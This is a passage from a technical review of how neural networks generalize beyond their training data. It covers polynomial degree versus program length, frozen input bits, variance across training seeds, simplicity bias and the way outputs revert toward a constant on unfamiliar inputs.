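The reason lies in the expansion of one hidden unit's output, (1 + b + w·x)², which contains a constant 1 and the terms w_i²x_i². These terms are also constant if every x_i is ±1, but they vary if x_i takes three values, and the model must then cancel them to keep its output fixed. Because the w_i² add up to about 1 in nearly every unit, output weights that cancel these terms also cancel most of the constant. The model then has to build its output from small random differences between units. These differences come from 2b, 2w1 and the sum of the w_i², whose variances are about 4/d, 4/d and 2/d. The 2w1 term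 comes from the frozen coordinate and accounts for 4/10, or 2/5, of the total variance.

The result depends heavily on the activation function. In simulations with 15 inputs, the model assigned 43% of the constant target to the frozen coordinate with ReLU, about 21% with a smoothed version of ReLU and less than 1% with a sigmoid. Making the random weights much smaller restored the lowest-degree solution for every activation except ReLU, and subtracting 1 from ReLU's output restored it there too. The paper proves the small-weight result for polynomial activations with no missing terms. The proof guarantees only the degree, so the model may still use a frozen coordinate if doing so doesn't raise the degree, as it did when the target was x2² + x2 + 1.

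Another theorem in the paper shows that random features models again learn an interpolator of the lowest degree, as in the Boolean case, if the q values of a feature are encoded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. For q = 2, these points are −1 and +1. The same model trained on the same records could therefore behave differently on unseen inputs depending on whether categories are encoded as integers or as points on a circle.

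Transformers gave mixed results. With inputs from −2 to 2, a constant target and x1 frozen at 1, a transformer learned the constant and ignored x1. The other task was to multiply x1 by x2, each of them −1, 0 or 1, when at least one of the two was always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 − 1, as in the Boolean case. The transformer instead learned a function of degree 4, very close to

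(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)/2.

On all nine pairs of values, this polynomial equals the smaller of x1 and x2. The rule "take the smaller value" fits the training data because the smaller of 1 and x is always x. At x1 = x2 = −1, the rule gives −1, while multiplication gives 1 and the min-degree interpolator gives −3. The transformer had learned a simple rule, but its simplicity is hard to see in the polynomial.

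The learning rate may have affected this result, which came from a rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate that led to the min-degree interpolator in the Boolean experiments. At the lower rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though the product x1x2 seemed likely to dominate. The Boolean runs also stopped once the loss was low, whereas these runs continued until the coefficients stabilized.

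### A decoder transformer that used bits it had never seen change

Zhou and colleagues looked for a Boolean task on which polynomial degree and program length make different predictions. Their target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. In half of the training examples, all the bits were 1. The other half had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1 in training.

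The researchers trained a small decoder transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. They then tested it on an equal mix of strings with a single 0 among the last five bits and strings of all 1s. It got every answer right.

The min-degree interpolator cannot do this, because it does not depend on bits that are constant in training. For these data it is x1 + x2 + … + x15 − 14, which gives 1 for the string of all 1s and 0 when one of the first 15 bits is 0. It also gives 1 when the only 0 is among the last five bits, so it would be right on the strings of all 1s and wrong on the rest, for an accuracy of 50%.

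Zhou and colleagues explain the result with RASP-L, their small language of transformer operations. A RASP-L program can apply a function to each token separately, and it can compare tokens and combine the values of those that match, as an attention layer does. It has no loops or branches, and it can do little with a token's position except compare it with other positions or move one step forward or back. One line can compute the AND of all the bits, because a single attention operation can search the whole string for a 0. Restricting the search to the first 15 positions would take extra instructions and would not improve the fit.

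They report that multilayer perceptrons, which have separate weights for each input bit, do not behave this way. So the simplest continuation depends on the architecture, because a perceptron has to learn what a 0 means at each position separately, while attention can apply what it has learned about a 0 at one position to the others.

The training data fit "all 20 bits must be 1" and "the first 15 bits must be 1" equally well. The transformer's answer counts as correct because the researchers chose the 20-bit rule as their target, so the result is not reassuring about triggers in general. If the last five bits had been status flags that the system should ignore, the same network would have changed its answer in response to a flag that never varied in training. On this task, a bias toward short programs made the network respond to an untrained trigger, while a bias toward low degree would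 have prevented that response.

The evidence is also narrow, because the training set contained only 16 distinct strings out of the 32,768 whose last five bits are 1. Abbe and colleagues normally trained on every string outside the withheld set.

### Irrelevant inputs and causal masks

In their 2024 version, Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND result is a boundary case, because all 20 bits matter to the target, whereas their theorem assumes that most bits are irrelevant. To test the effect of irrelevant bits, they trained a transformer on the parity of four bits, with one of the four frozen. When the input contained only those four bits, the transformer almost recovered the true parity. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the parity of the three bits that varied, which is the min-degree interpolator. On a two-bit parity with the pair (−1, −1) withheld, the transformer was close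 to the min-degree interpolator even without many extra bits.

This shows that irrelevant inputs can bring the low-degree preference back, but the researchers did not add irrelevant bits to the AND task. Even that experiment might not settle the dispute, because program length could also favor ignoring the five frozen bits. If only 20 of 40 bits mattered, a program that searched the whole string for a 0 would no longer fit the training data. The program would need some way to pick out the relevant positions, and one that included the five frozen positions might be no shorter than one that left them out.

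The two experiments also differed in architecture and training objective. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder to predict tokens, while Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder with a single numerical output, using squared error. To examine one of these differences, Abbe and colleagues gave their transformer a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones, as in a decoder. The target was the product of two of 16 bits, with one of the two frozen at 1. They tested the masked transformer with and without positional embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each token's position.

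| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage without positional embeddings | Leakage with positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 | x0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x0x1 | x1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x14x15 | x14 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x14x15 | x15 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x2x8 | x2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x2x8 | x8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x7x13 | x7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x7x13 | x13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the leakage is α, flipping the frozen bit multiplies the output by 1 − 2α. At a leakage of 0.02, the output hardly changes. At 0.17, about two-thirds of it remains. At 0.47 and 0.55, it falls almost to zero, so small differences between runs could decide its sign.

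The two large values occurred when the frozen bit was the first or last in the string. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida noted a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the first and last tokens dominate the output. Without positional embeddings, a causal transformer must infer a token's position from how many tokens come before it, and the ends of the string may be the easiest positions to recognize. Whatever the explanation, a flag that has almost no effect in the middle of an input could disrupt the output if it were placed at the start.

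### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Length generalization, in which a network trains on short inputs and then handles longer ones, tests both measures more broadly. Abbe and colleagues apply polynomial degree to it by fixing the number of bits and treating the number of −1s as the length. If training strings contain at most r of them, exactly one polynomial of degree r or less fits the data. For the parity of three bits and r = 1, that polynomial is x1 + x2 + x3 − 2. It gives −3 on a string with two −1s, where the correct parity is 1.

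The errors grow quickly with the number of bits. For the parity of k bits, the mean squared error of the min-degree interpolator exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). With k = 15 and r = 7, this is about 11.8 million, although the correct outputs are all ±1. Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer network on the 15-bit parity. As they lowered the limit on the number of −1s, the network learned less of the full product and more low-degree terms, which is the direction the theory predicts.

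Polynomial degree assumes a fixed set of variables, so it doesn't apply to a task whose number of inputs grows, but RASP-L programs run on inputs of any length. Zhou and colleagues tested their conjecture about short programs and diverse training data by comparing tasks for which they could write a short program with tasks for which they could not.

The clearest comparison is between two versions of copying. If every token in a sequence is different, a transformer can find the current token's earlier occurrence and output the token that followed it, which is easy to write in RASP-L. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied 50 tokens perfectly. If a sequence contains only two kinds of token, the current token has many earlier occurrences, so the network needs exact arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids. Transformers failed to generalize in this case. The two tasks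 look almost the same, so someone relying on an everyday sense of simplicity would not have predicted the difference.

Transformers also generalized well when sorting numbers and finding the most frequent token in a sequence. But they did no better than chance on ordinary addition and parity once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. Researchers had already reported failures on both tasks, so these two results alone give the theory limited support.

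Changing the format of a task is a better test, because the theory predicts which changes should help. For parity, Zhou and colleagues marked each position with a letter and had the network write down a running result each time it reached a 1, so that each step needed only a simple update. All the models trained on lengths of 40 or more then solved length 50 perfectly. For addition, they used the same position marks and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first, so it could work out each carry from the previous digit. Most runs with training lengths above 40 then added 50-digit numbers correctly, even when a carry passed through every digit. The models failed on those long carries when the answer was in the usual order.

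An intermediate step can also hurt learning and generalization. For the most-frequent-token task, the networks wrote a sorted list of counts before answering. Producing this list takes a more complicated RASP-L program than the original task, even though the list looks helpful to a person. The networks learned more slowly, generalized worse, and gave less accurate final answers.

Generalization depended on the training data, as the conjecture requires. A counting model trained only on sequences of one length did not generalize at all. Models trained on addition with the answer in the usual order began to generalize to long carries when the researchers made sure that training contained carries of many lengths. Models therefore seem to handle an unseen length correctly only when the seen lengths vary enough to expose shortcuts, whereas a frozen flag doesn't vary at all.

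Even successful networks may learn only part of a program. Zhou and colleagues gave counting models sequences of random numbers that no correct count would contain. The models nearly always started at the right number and added 1 to the most recent number, whatever came before it. But those trained on shorter sequences did not reliably stop at the end value, and some stopped too early. A failure in a single step like this would be hard to find by testing the other steps.

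### How far each measure predicted behavior in advance

The min-degree interpolator gives numerical predictions before training. On the three 15-bit targets, it correctly predicted which wrong function the encoder transformers would learn, including the coefficients. Abbe and colleagues also used it to design a training schedule for parity. They started with strings containing few −1s and gradually allowed more, expecting the network to learn the relevant bits in stages. A multilayer network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but the same network failed without the schedule, even with 100,000 examples.

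Nobody predicted how far this success would extend. Researchers found by experiment that causal masks, learning rates and a third input value can weaken or break the pattern. The theorem for random features doesn't cover transformers, so the theory doesn't predict what a transformer will learn when it departs from the min-degree interpolator.

Program length gives less precise predictions but applies to more tasks. It correctly predicted which reformatted tasks networks would generalize on, and it explains the AND result. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. In practice, a task counts as simple if a skilled person manages to write a short program for it, and a shorter program that nobody thought of could fit the training data and behave differently on other inputs. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far a network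 will generalize, or how varied its training data must be.

Without an exact count of program length for this architecture, program length can't explain why the transformer learned to take the smaller of two values rather than multiply them. Both rules are short programs that fit the same data. A bias toward minimum operations might account for both cases in which a transformer departed from the min-degree interpolator, since RASP-L includes a minimum operation and AND is the minimum of a set of bits.

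The two measures can make opposite predictions about a flag that never changed in training. Minimum degree always predicts that the network will ignore the flag, while program length predicts that it will respond if a rule that reads every position is shorter than one that leaves the flag out. Language models have some features that went with ignoring a frozen bit in these small experiments, and at least one that went with responding to it. Most of a language model's input is irrelevant to any given answer, and the model usually has information about position, both of which went with ignoring the bit. But it also applies the same operations at every position, which helped the AND transformer respond to bits that had never changed. The Boolean theorem's guarantee also doesn't extend to tokens, which have thousands of possible values.

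## Experiments with ambiguous training data and repeated training runs

Researchers can record a network's output on every possible 15-bit input, but not on every possible image or sentence. For images and sentences, they build training data that two or more known rules fit equally well, then test the network on inputs where the rules disagree. Suppose every square in a training set is red and every circle is blue. A network can fit the data by shape or by color, and its answer to a blue square shows which one it uses.

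Repeated runs show whether a simplicity bias is strong enough to determine which of the rules a network learns. The runs usually differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. If they do equally well on ordinary test data but disagree about blue squares, neither the data nor the bias has determined the rule. When training yields equally good models that behave differently on other inputs, the problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made the problem prominent.

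Finding an uncommon outcome can take many runs. If networks learn a harmful rule in 5% of runs, the chance of never seeing it is 77% with five runs and 8% with 50.

### Copying a single image

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, used a training set of one example. The input was a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten 7, and the desired output was the same image. The rules "copy the input" and "always draw this 7" both fit this example perfectly.

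A fully connected network with one layer copied the part of a new image that was parallel to the training image. In the perpendicular directions its weights kept their random initial values, so its output on an unrelated image looked like noise. Deeper fully connected networks, including linear ones, tended to output the training image, a 7, whatever the input.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, copied new images fairly accurately when they had up to five layers. At intermediate depths they acted like edge detectors, which fits neither of the two rules, and with 20 layers they drew the 7.

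Some of this copying does not require a simplicity bias. A single convolutional layer with a 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights for a gray image, and each of the 784 pixels in the training image gives one equation for them. If the patches around the pixels are varied enough, only one set of weights fits, and it copies every image. A 29-by-29 filter has 841 weights, too many for 784 equations to determine. In five-layer networks, larger filters made the copies blurrier, and filters that covered the whole image strongly biased the networks toward the constant output.

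Polynomial degree and average sensitivity both rank a constant output as simpler than copying, so neither explains why shallow convolutional networks copied. A deep convolutional network, with 20 layers, copied other kinds of image reasonably well once it was trained on more data (60,000 digits). After the same training, fully connected networks with one and ten layers copied new digits but failed to copy images that weren't digits.

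### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which many features each predict the label perfectly. They ranked features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, the first of 50 coordinates was positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needed one piece. Each of the other 49 coordinates had five regions that alternated between the classes, so the boundary needed four.

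Replacing some coordinates with values from randomly chosen examples showed which ones a trained network used. The network separated the classes no better than chance when the simple coordinate was randomized, but it still separated them perfectly when all 49 complex coordinates were randomized. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide fully connected network still did not use the complex coordinates when there were 249 of them.

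These tests included inputs whose first coordinate indicated one class and whose remaining 49 indicated the other. Such inputs had probability zero during training, when all 50 coordinates indicated the same class. The networks still classified them consistently, using the simple first coordinate.

The pattern also appeared when four standard image networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. The networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

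Networks relied on a simple feature even when complex features were more reliable. Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited a classifier using it alone to 95% accuracy. The complex coordinates, now with seven regions each, still predicted the label perfectly. Without the simple coordinate, networks learned the complex ones and scored 100% on test data. With it, they scored 94% to 95%, and randomizing the complex coordinates made almost no difference.

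An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks, still relied only on the simplest feature, as expected if the simplicity bias is strong. Because the networks shared this reliance, a small change to the simple feature was enough to make them all misclassify inputs.

These results depend on knowing in advance what the features are. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that can apply to any dataset. A projection P keeps the part of an input that lies along a few chosen directions. A network f has the bias if three conditions hold:

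- P keeps far fewer directions than the input has.
- Combining the part of one input that P keeps with the rest of another leaves the output close to f's output on the first input.
- Another network can still predict the label accurately from the part that P discards.

Without the last condition, the definition would also cover a network that ignores useless information.

They proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a broad class of data. The coordinates must be independent of one another once the label is known. One of them, x1, must separate the classes with a single cut and a margin γ of at least 1, and none of the others may do so, although at least one must determine the label. The network must start from weights that let it learn features, and gradient flow must converge. The trained network is then, up to a positive factor,

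f(x) = ReLU(γx1 + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx1).

This formula holds at every input, including those outside the training support. Changing any other coordinate has no effect. But the theorem requires every other coordinate to take the values −1 and +1 in one class and 0 in the other, so it doesn't cover frozen coordinates.

Morwani and colleagues looked for the bias in real images by training a one-hidden-layer classifier on features that a pretrained network computes from photographs. On a two-class dataset, they combined one direction of one image's features with the remaining 2,047 directions of another's. The classifier gave the first image's label 89.9% of the time, compared with 93.1% accuracy on unmixed images. The mixing still changed its scores by about 29%, so the other directions had some effect.

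Independent runs made very similar mistakes on ordinary test images, with 93% to 100% overlap across four datasets. However, the runs shared a pretrained network, and this agreement may not extend to unusual images.

### Runs that agree on ordinary tests and disagree elsewhere

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much training runs can disagree. They used BERT, an early transformer language model that had already learned from a large body of text. In 100 separate runs, they fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

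All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the training distribution, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. This fails for "The nurse thanked the pilot," which does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse." The table gives accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which this shortcut fails, where random guessing would score 50%.

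| Kind of pair | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Passives were the only row in which every run scored near zero. If a bias toward the shortcut had determined the models' behavior, every row would have shown this result. On the other pairs, some models nearly always used the shortcut and others often avoided it. The same training procedure can therefore produce almost the same behavior in every run on one kind of unusual input but different behavior across runs on another.

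McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. They propose stronger built-in biases or more varied training data as remedies. Later work supports part of this account. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that used the word-overlap shortcut lie in a separate basin of the loss from models that generalized better.

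Some variation between runs can come from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation did not come from the test set. Chance on individual test items cannot explain the variation that McCoy and colleagues found. In their runs, accuracy on swapped subjects and objects had a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent random answers would vary that much only on a test of fewer than ten items.

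In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a trained image classifier to unlabeled, blurred photographs by minimizing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Five runs from the same classifier, each with a different seed, ended with almost identical entropies, from 0.241 to 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Although every run had adapted to the blurred images themselves, equally confident classifiers could still give different answers because the images had no labels.

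### Grammar rules and the rest of the training data

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how training data affect which of two grammar rules a model learns. One task was to turn statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules move "will" in "The baker will call the guests who can sing," so they give the same question. For "The baker who can sing will call," the first rule gives "Can the baker who sing will call?" and the second gives the correct question, "Will the baker who can sing call?"

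The second statement is center-embedded, meaning that another clause interrupts its main clause. The training data contained no questions formed from such statements, but it did contain other statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these statements while keeping the question examples the same, and trained small transformers from 50 random seeds on each version. Every run was perfect on new examples of the kind seen in training.

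All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule when none of the copied statements were center-embedded, but runs strongly favored it when all of them were. The copied statements don't directly show how to form a question, so both rules still fit all the training data. Qin and colleagues explain that a model must track which subject belongs to which verb to predict the words of a center-embedded sentence, and that a tree-like representation does this more efficiently than one based on word order. Training data can therefore influence how a model responds to inputs absent from training without containing any examples of that response.

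With mixed data, the results depended more on the seed. Some runs switched between good and bad performance on the test questions during training, while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed stable. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100% on the test questions. When 10% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, some settled runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, so an average of, for example, 60% would not describe any of them.

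Larger studies have since found similar clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into one group that generalized well and another that did poorly. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

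Networks with one layer never generalized to the longer numbers, even though they were perfect at the trained lengths. Runs that did generalize appeared abruptly at three layers, and their share then grew gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could mistake this gradual change in probability for a sudden gain in ability.

Zhao and colleagues also tested language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training from 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split between near-zero accuracy and at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or above, and the smaller model's runs did too when questions made up more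 than 20% of the data. A larger model or a larger share of relevant data can thus make runs more consistent, but these models were tested on a format that was present in training.

### How the preferred feature changes with the amount of data

Marty and colleagues propose a compression theory to explain why a network may prefer different features at different dataset sizes. They consider a sender and a receiver who both have the training inputs, where the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, the sender first describes a rule, then sends the extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. A short but inaccurate rule needs fewer bits in the first part but more in the second.

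Let a complex rule take ΔL more bits to describe than a simple one and save ΔD bits per label on average. The complex rule becomes cheaper when the number of examples exceeds

N* = ΔL/ΔD.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether the digit in an image was at least 5. The images were colored, and the relationship between color and label was reversed between two environments. In one experiment, 75% of examples came from the same environment, so color predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always predicted it. Color therefore leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and shape leaves none. If shape took 1,000 more bits to describe, the preferred feature would change from color to shape at about 1,230 examples. The networks did move from color to shape as the training set grew.

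In another experiment, the two environments were equally common, so color alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape now predicted the label only 85% of the time. A watermark at the edge of each image identified the environment, and color and watermark together predicted the label perfectly. But to use the watermark, a network had to memorize 50 random patterns for each environment. Shape leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. If the watermark rule took 10,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it would give a shorter total description of the rule and the labels beyond about 16,400 examples. As the theory predicts, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones.

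More data can therefore help or harm. With more examples, a network may learn a reliable feature instead of a simpler shortcut, but with still more, it may learn a complicated feature that works only in the training environments. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can act as regularization in such cases.

To predict the changes, the researchers estimated each feature's description length. For each feature, they shuffled all the others to make them uninformative, then trained networks on increasing amounts of this data. At each stage, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next block of labels than a fully trained network would. The description length is the sum of these differences. A feature counts as simple if networks can learn it from few examples.

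They then trained new networks on the unshuffled images, varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and found the dataset size at which the most influential feature changed. Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. More watermarks delayed the change, as a larger ΔL implies, although the figure caption gives the opposite direction. The theory predicts an abrupt change, but the networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while.

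The fit is good, but the experiments used only small fully connected networks on simple images. The measure of simplicity also comes from the same kind of network, so the result mainly shows that how quickly such a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it uses when both are available. It doesn't show that a general measure such as Lempel-Ziv compression would give the same predictions.

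The theory may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using an unreliable feature. They had enough data to learn the complex features when the simple one was unavailable, but not necessarily enough to switch from it. The simple feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, and encoding the label of each of those takes one extra bit, or 0.1 bits per example on average. Suppose that a network trained on the complex features alone guesses until it has seen 10,000 examples and then applies the complex rule correctly. By the measure of Marty and colleagues, this rule takes about 10,000 bits. If the simple rule takes very few, a network with both available should switch to the complex rule only at about 100,000 examples, ten times as many as it needs to learn that rule alone.

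### Features that vary together and triggers that never appear

In the simplest of these designs, two features u and v each take both values, +1 and −1, during training, but they always agree. An input where they disagree is a new combination of familiar values, and the free term is (1 − uv)D(x). For example, a system might always have seen an administrator's name together with an administrator's password, and the trigger might be the name without the password.

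The experiments are evidence that a simplicity bias can determine how a network responds to such combinations, which are absent from training. It does so most reliably when one feature is much simpler than the other. If u and v are equally simple and the target is their shared value, the min-degree interpolator is (u + v)/2, which equals 0 when they disagree. Small differences between training runs could then determine the answer.

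Because u and v vary, a network can reduce its training loss by using either one, which makes them competing predictors of the labels. A frozen flag is not a competing predictor, because a feature that never changes cannot help the network tell training examples apart. A preference for color over shape therefore doesn't show how strongly the network will respond if the flag changes.

The formula for N* also separates rare triggers from absent ones. Suppose a special response to a trigger takes 40 bits to describe and saves 10 bits each time the trigger occurs. If one training example in 100,000 contains the trigger, the response saves an average of 0.0001 bits per example and becomes worth learning at 400,000 examples. If the trigger never occurs, the response saves nothing, so the ideal learner leaves it out, but only if the response needs extra bits. A rule learned for other reasons may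 extend to the trigger without extra bits, as in the experiment where a transformer that learned the AND of 20 bits responded to five that had never changed in training.

Repeated runs can still help with frozen flags. A tester can change the flag and compare the answers from many runs without knowing which answer is right. Wide disagreement would show that training had not determined the response. But the tester must already suspect the flag. The 100 BERT models, for example, looked almost identical until McCoy and colleagues chose test sentences that revealed their differences.

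Agreement between runs is harder to interpret than disagreement. All 100 models gave wrong answers on nearly all the passives, so consistent responses can be wrong. Consistency also doesn't show that simplicity is the cause, because the models started from the same pretrained weights, and a tendency already in those weights could have survived in every run. Research on whether fine-tuned language models prefer narrow or general solutions has the same problem. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the shared starting point, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining as well, which is rarely affordable for large models.

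## Observed outputs of classifiers as inputs move away from the training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave ordinary trained networks inputs that differed more and more from their training data, and found that the outputs often drift toward a single constant. In the experiments with ambiguous data, by contrast, researchers knew in advance which rules a network might follow.

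### The best output without an input

They call this constant the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored.

Suppose 70% of a classifier's training examples belong to class A and 30% to class B. If the classifier always gives A the probability p, its average cross-entropy loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

Suppose 70% of a classifier's training examples belong to class A and 30% to class B. If it gives every input the same probability p of being A, its average cross-entropy loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. A classifier that reverts completely to this constant prediction would therefore output 70% A and 30% B for every unfamiliar input. If it had to choose a class for such an input, it would always choose A.

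The constant depends on the loss. With squared error and labels of +1 for A and −1 for B, it is the average label, 0.4. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the constants are those of all the training labels.

### Outputs on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues used these three losses on seven image datasets and one text dataset. They used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for the text. The shifts from the training data included synthetic ones, such as blurred faces and corrupted photographs, and natural ones, such as sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new users.

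"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" measured how far a test set was from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution, for all three losses and for both images and text.

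A simpler explanation for part of this trend is that the classifier's scores shrink to zero. If all classes are equally common, such a classifier also approaches the optimal constant solution, because equal scores give equal probabilities. But shrinking outputs would not explain why the Gaussian models predicted larger standard deviations on less familiar inputs.

The results are averages over test sets, so individual inputs could behave differently. For the product reviews, the researchers kept only the test examples that the model misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice could have moved the average toward the constant.

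### How the input's signal fades

Kang and colleagues found that each layer's weight matrix responds mainly to a limited set of directions, and that the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so multiplying those features by the weights produces a weaker signal. This weakening compounds across layers, so an unfamiliar input that keeps 60% of the usual signal at each of four layers would end with only 13% of it. As the signal weakens, the output depends more and more on the constants added at each layer, which are the same for every input.

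In the 70/30 example, suppose the classifier's score is the remaining signal plus a constant of 0.85, which alone gives A a probability of 70%. Suppose also that the signal is +4 for a typical A and −5 for a typical B.

| Share of signal remaining | Probability of A for a typical A | Probability of A for a typical B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 59% |
| 0% | 70% | 70% |

Kang and colleagues measured each step in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in later layers shrank and the features overlapped less with the weights' main directions. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. The signal also shrank in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with batch normalization, layer normalization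 or neither.

Later work on detecting unfamiliar inputs gives mixed support. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also finds that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features closer to zero than familiar inputs do. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports behavior that violates basic assumptions of detectors that rely on feature size, and suggests that these detectors might need special training schemes. Fading may therefore not occur in every trained network.

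### What the proofs establish

Kang and colleagues' proofs for this mechanism cover a simpler kind of network, a two-class ReLU classifier with no bias terms, trained by gradient flow on an exponential loss with inputs of norm at most 1. They argue that when such a network is deep and wide, each weight matrix ends up responding mainly to one direction, so an input whose features miss that direction at any layer should produce a small output. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs miss it.

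The printed bound is also too loose to force the output to be small. It has the form

C0(ε + C2^(−1/L) · sqrt((L + 1)/L)),

where ε limits the features' size along the favored direction, L is the number of layers, and C0 and C2 are constants. Even when ε is zero, the bound approaches C0 as L grows. But the assumed limits on the weights already keep the output at or below C0 for every input of length at most 1. The case for fading therefore depends on the measurements.

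Another result concerns networks with one constant, b, added to the output. Training pushes b toward the sign of the summed labels of the margin points, the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. If seven of ten margin points are A, the sum is +4 and b favors A, as the optimal constant solution does. If only three are A, b favors B, even though A is more common in the training data. Because b keeps growing during training on this loss, it can differ in size from the optimal constant solution even when it has the same sign. With no signal from the input, the network would become ever more confident in A instead of staying at the optimal 70%.

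### Fading signals and growth along rays

The networks in these proofs also show the linear growth along rays described earlier. This is compatible with fading because the signal weakens when an input turns away from familiar directions and strengthens when the input gets longer. In the 70/30 example, an input that keeps a tenth of the signal has 0.4 instead of 4. If the signal grows in proportion to the input's length, making the input ten times longer restores the signal to 4, and making it a hundred times longer raises the signal to 40, which makes the classifier almost certain. Pixel values have a maximum, so ordinary image shifts can't continue far along a ray.

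*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between reversion and growth to softmax outputs, normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs. Softmax alone doesn't cause reversion, because growing scores push one class's probability toward 100%, far from 70/30. Normalization isn't necessary, because Kang and colleagues found that signals also fade in networks without it. Limiting the output isn't enough for reversion either. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid activations on y = x² between −3 and 3, its output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, far above the average of x² over that range, which is 3.

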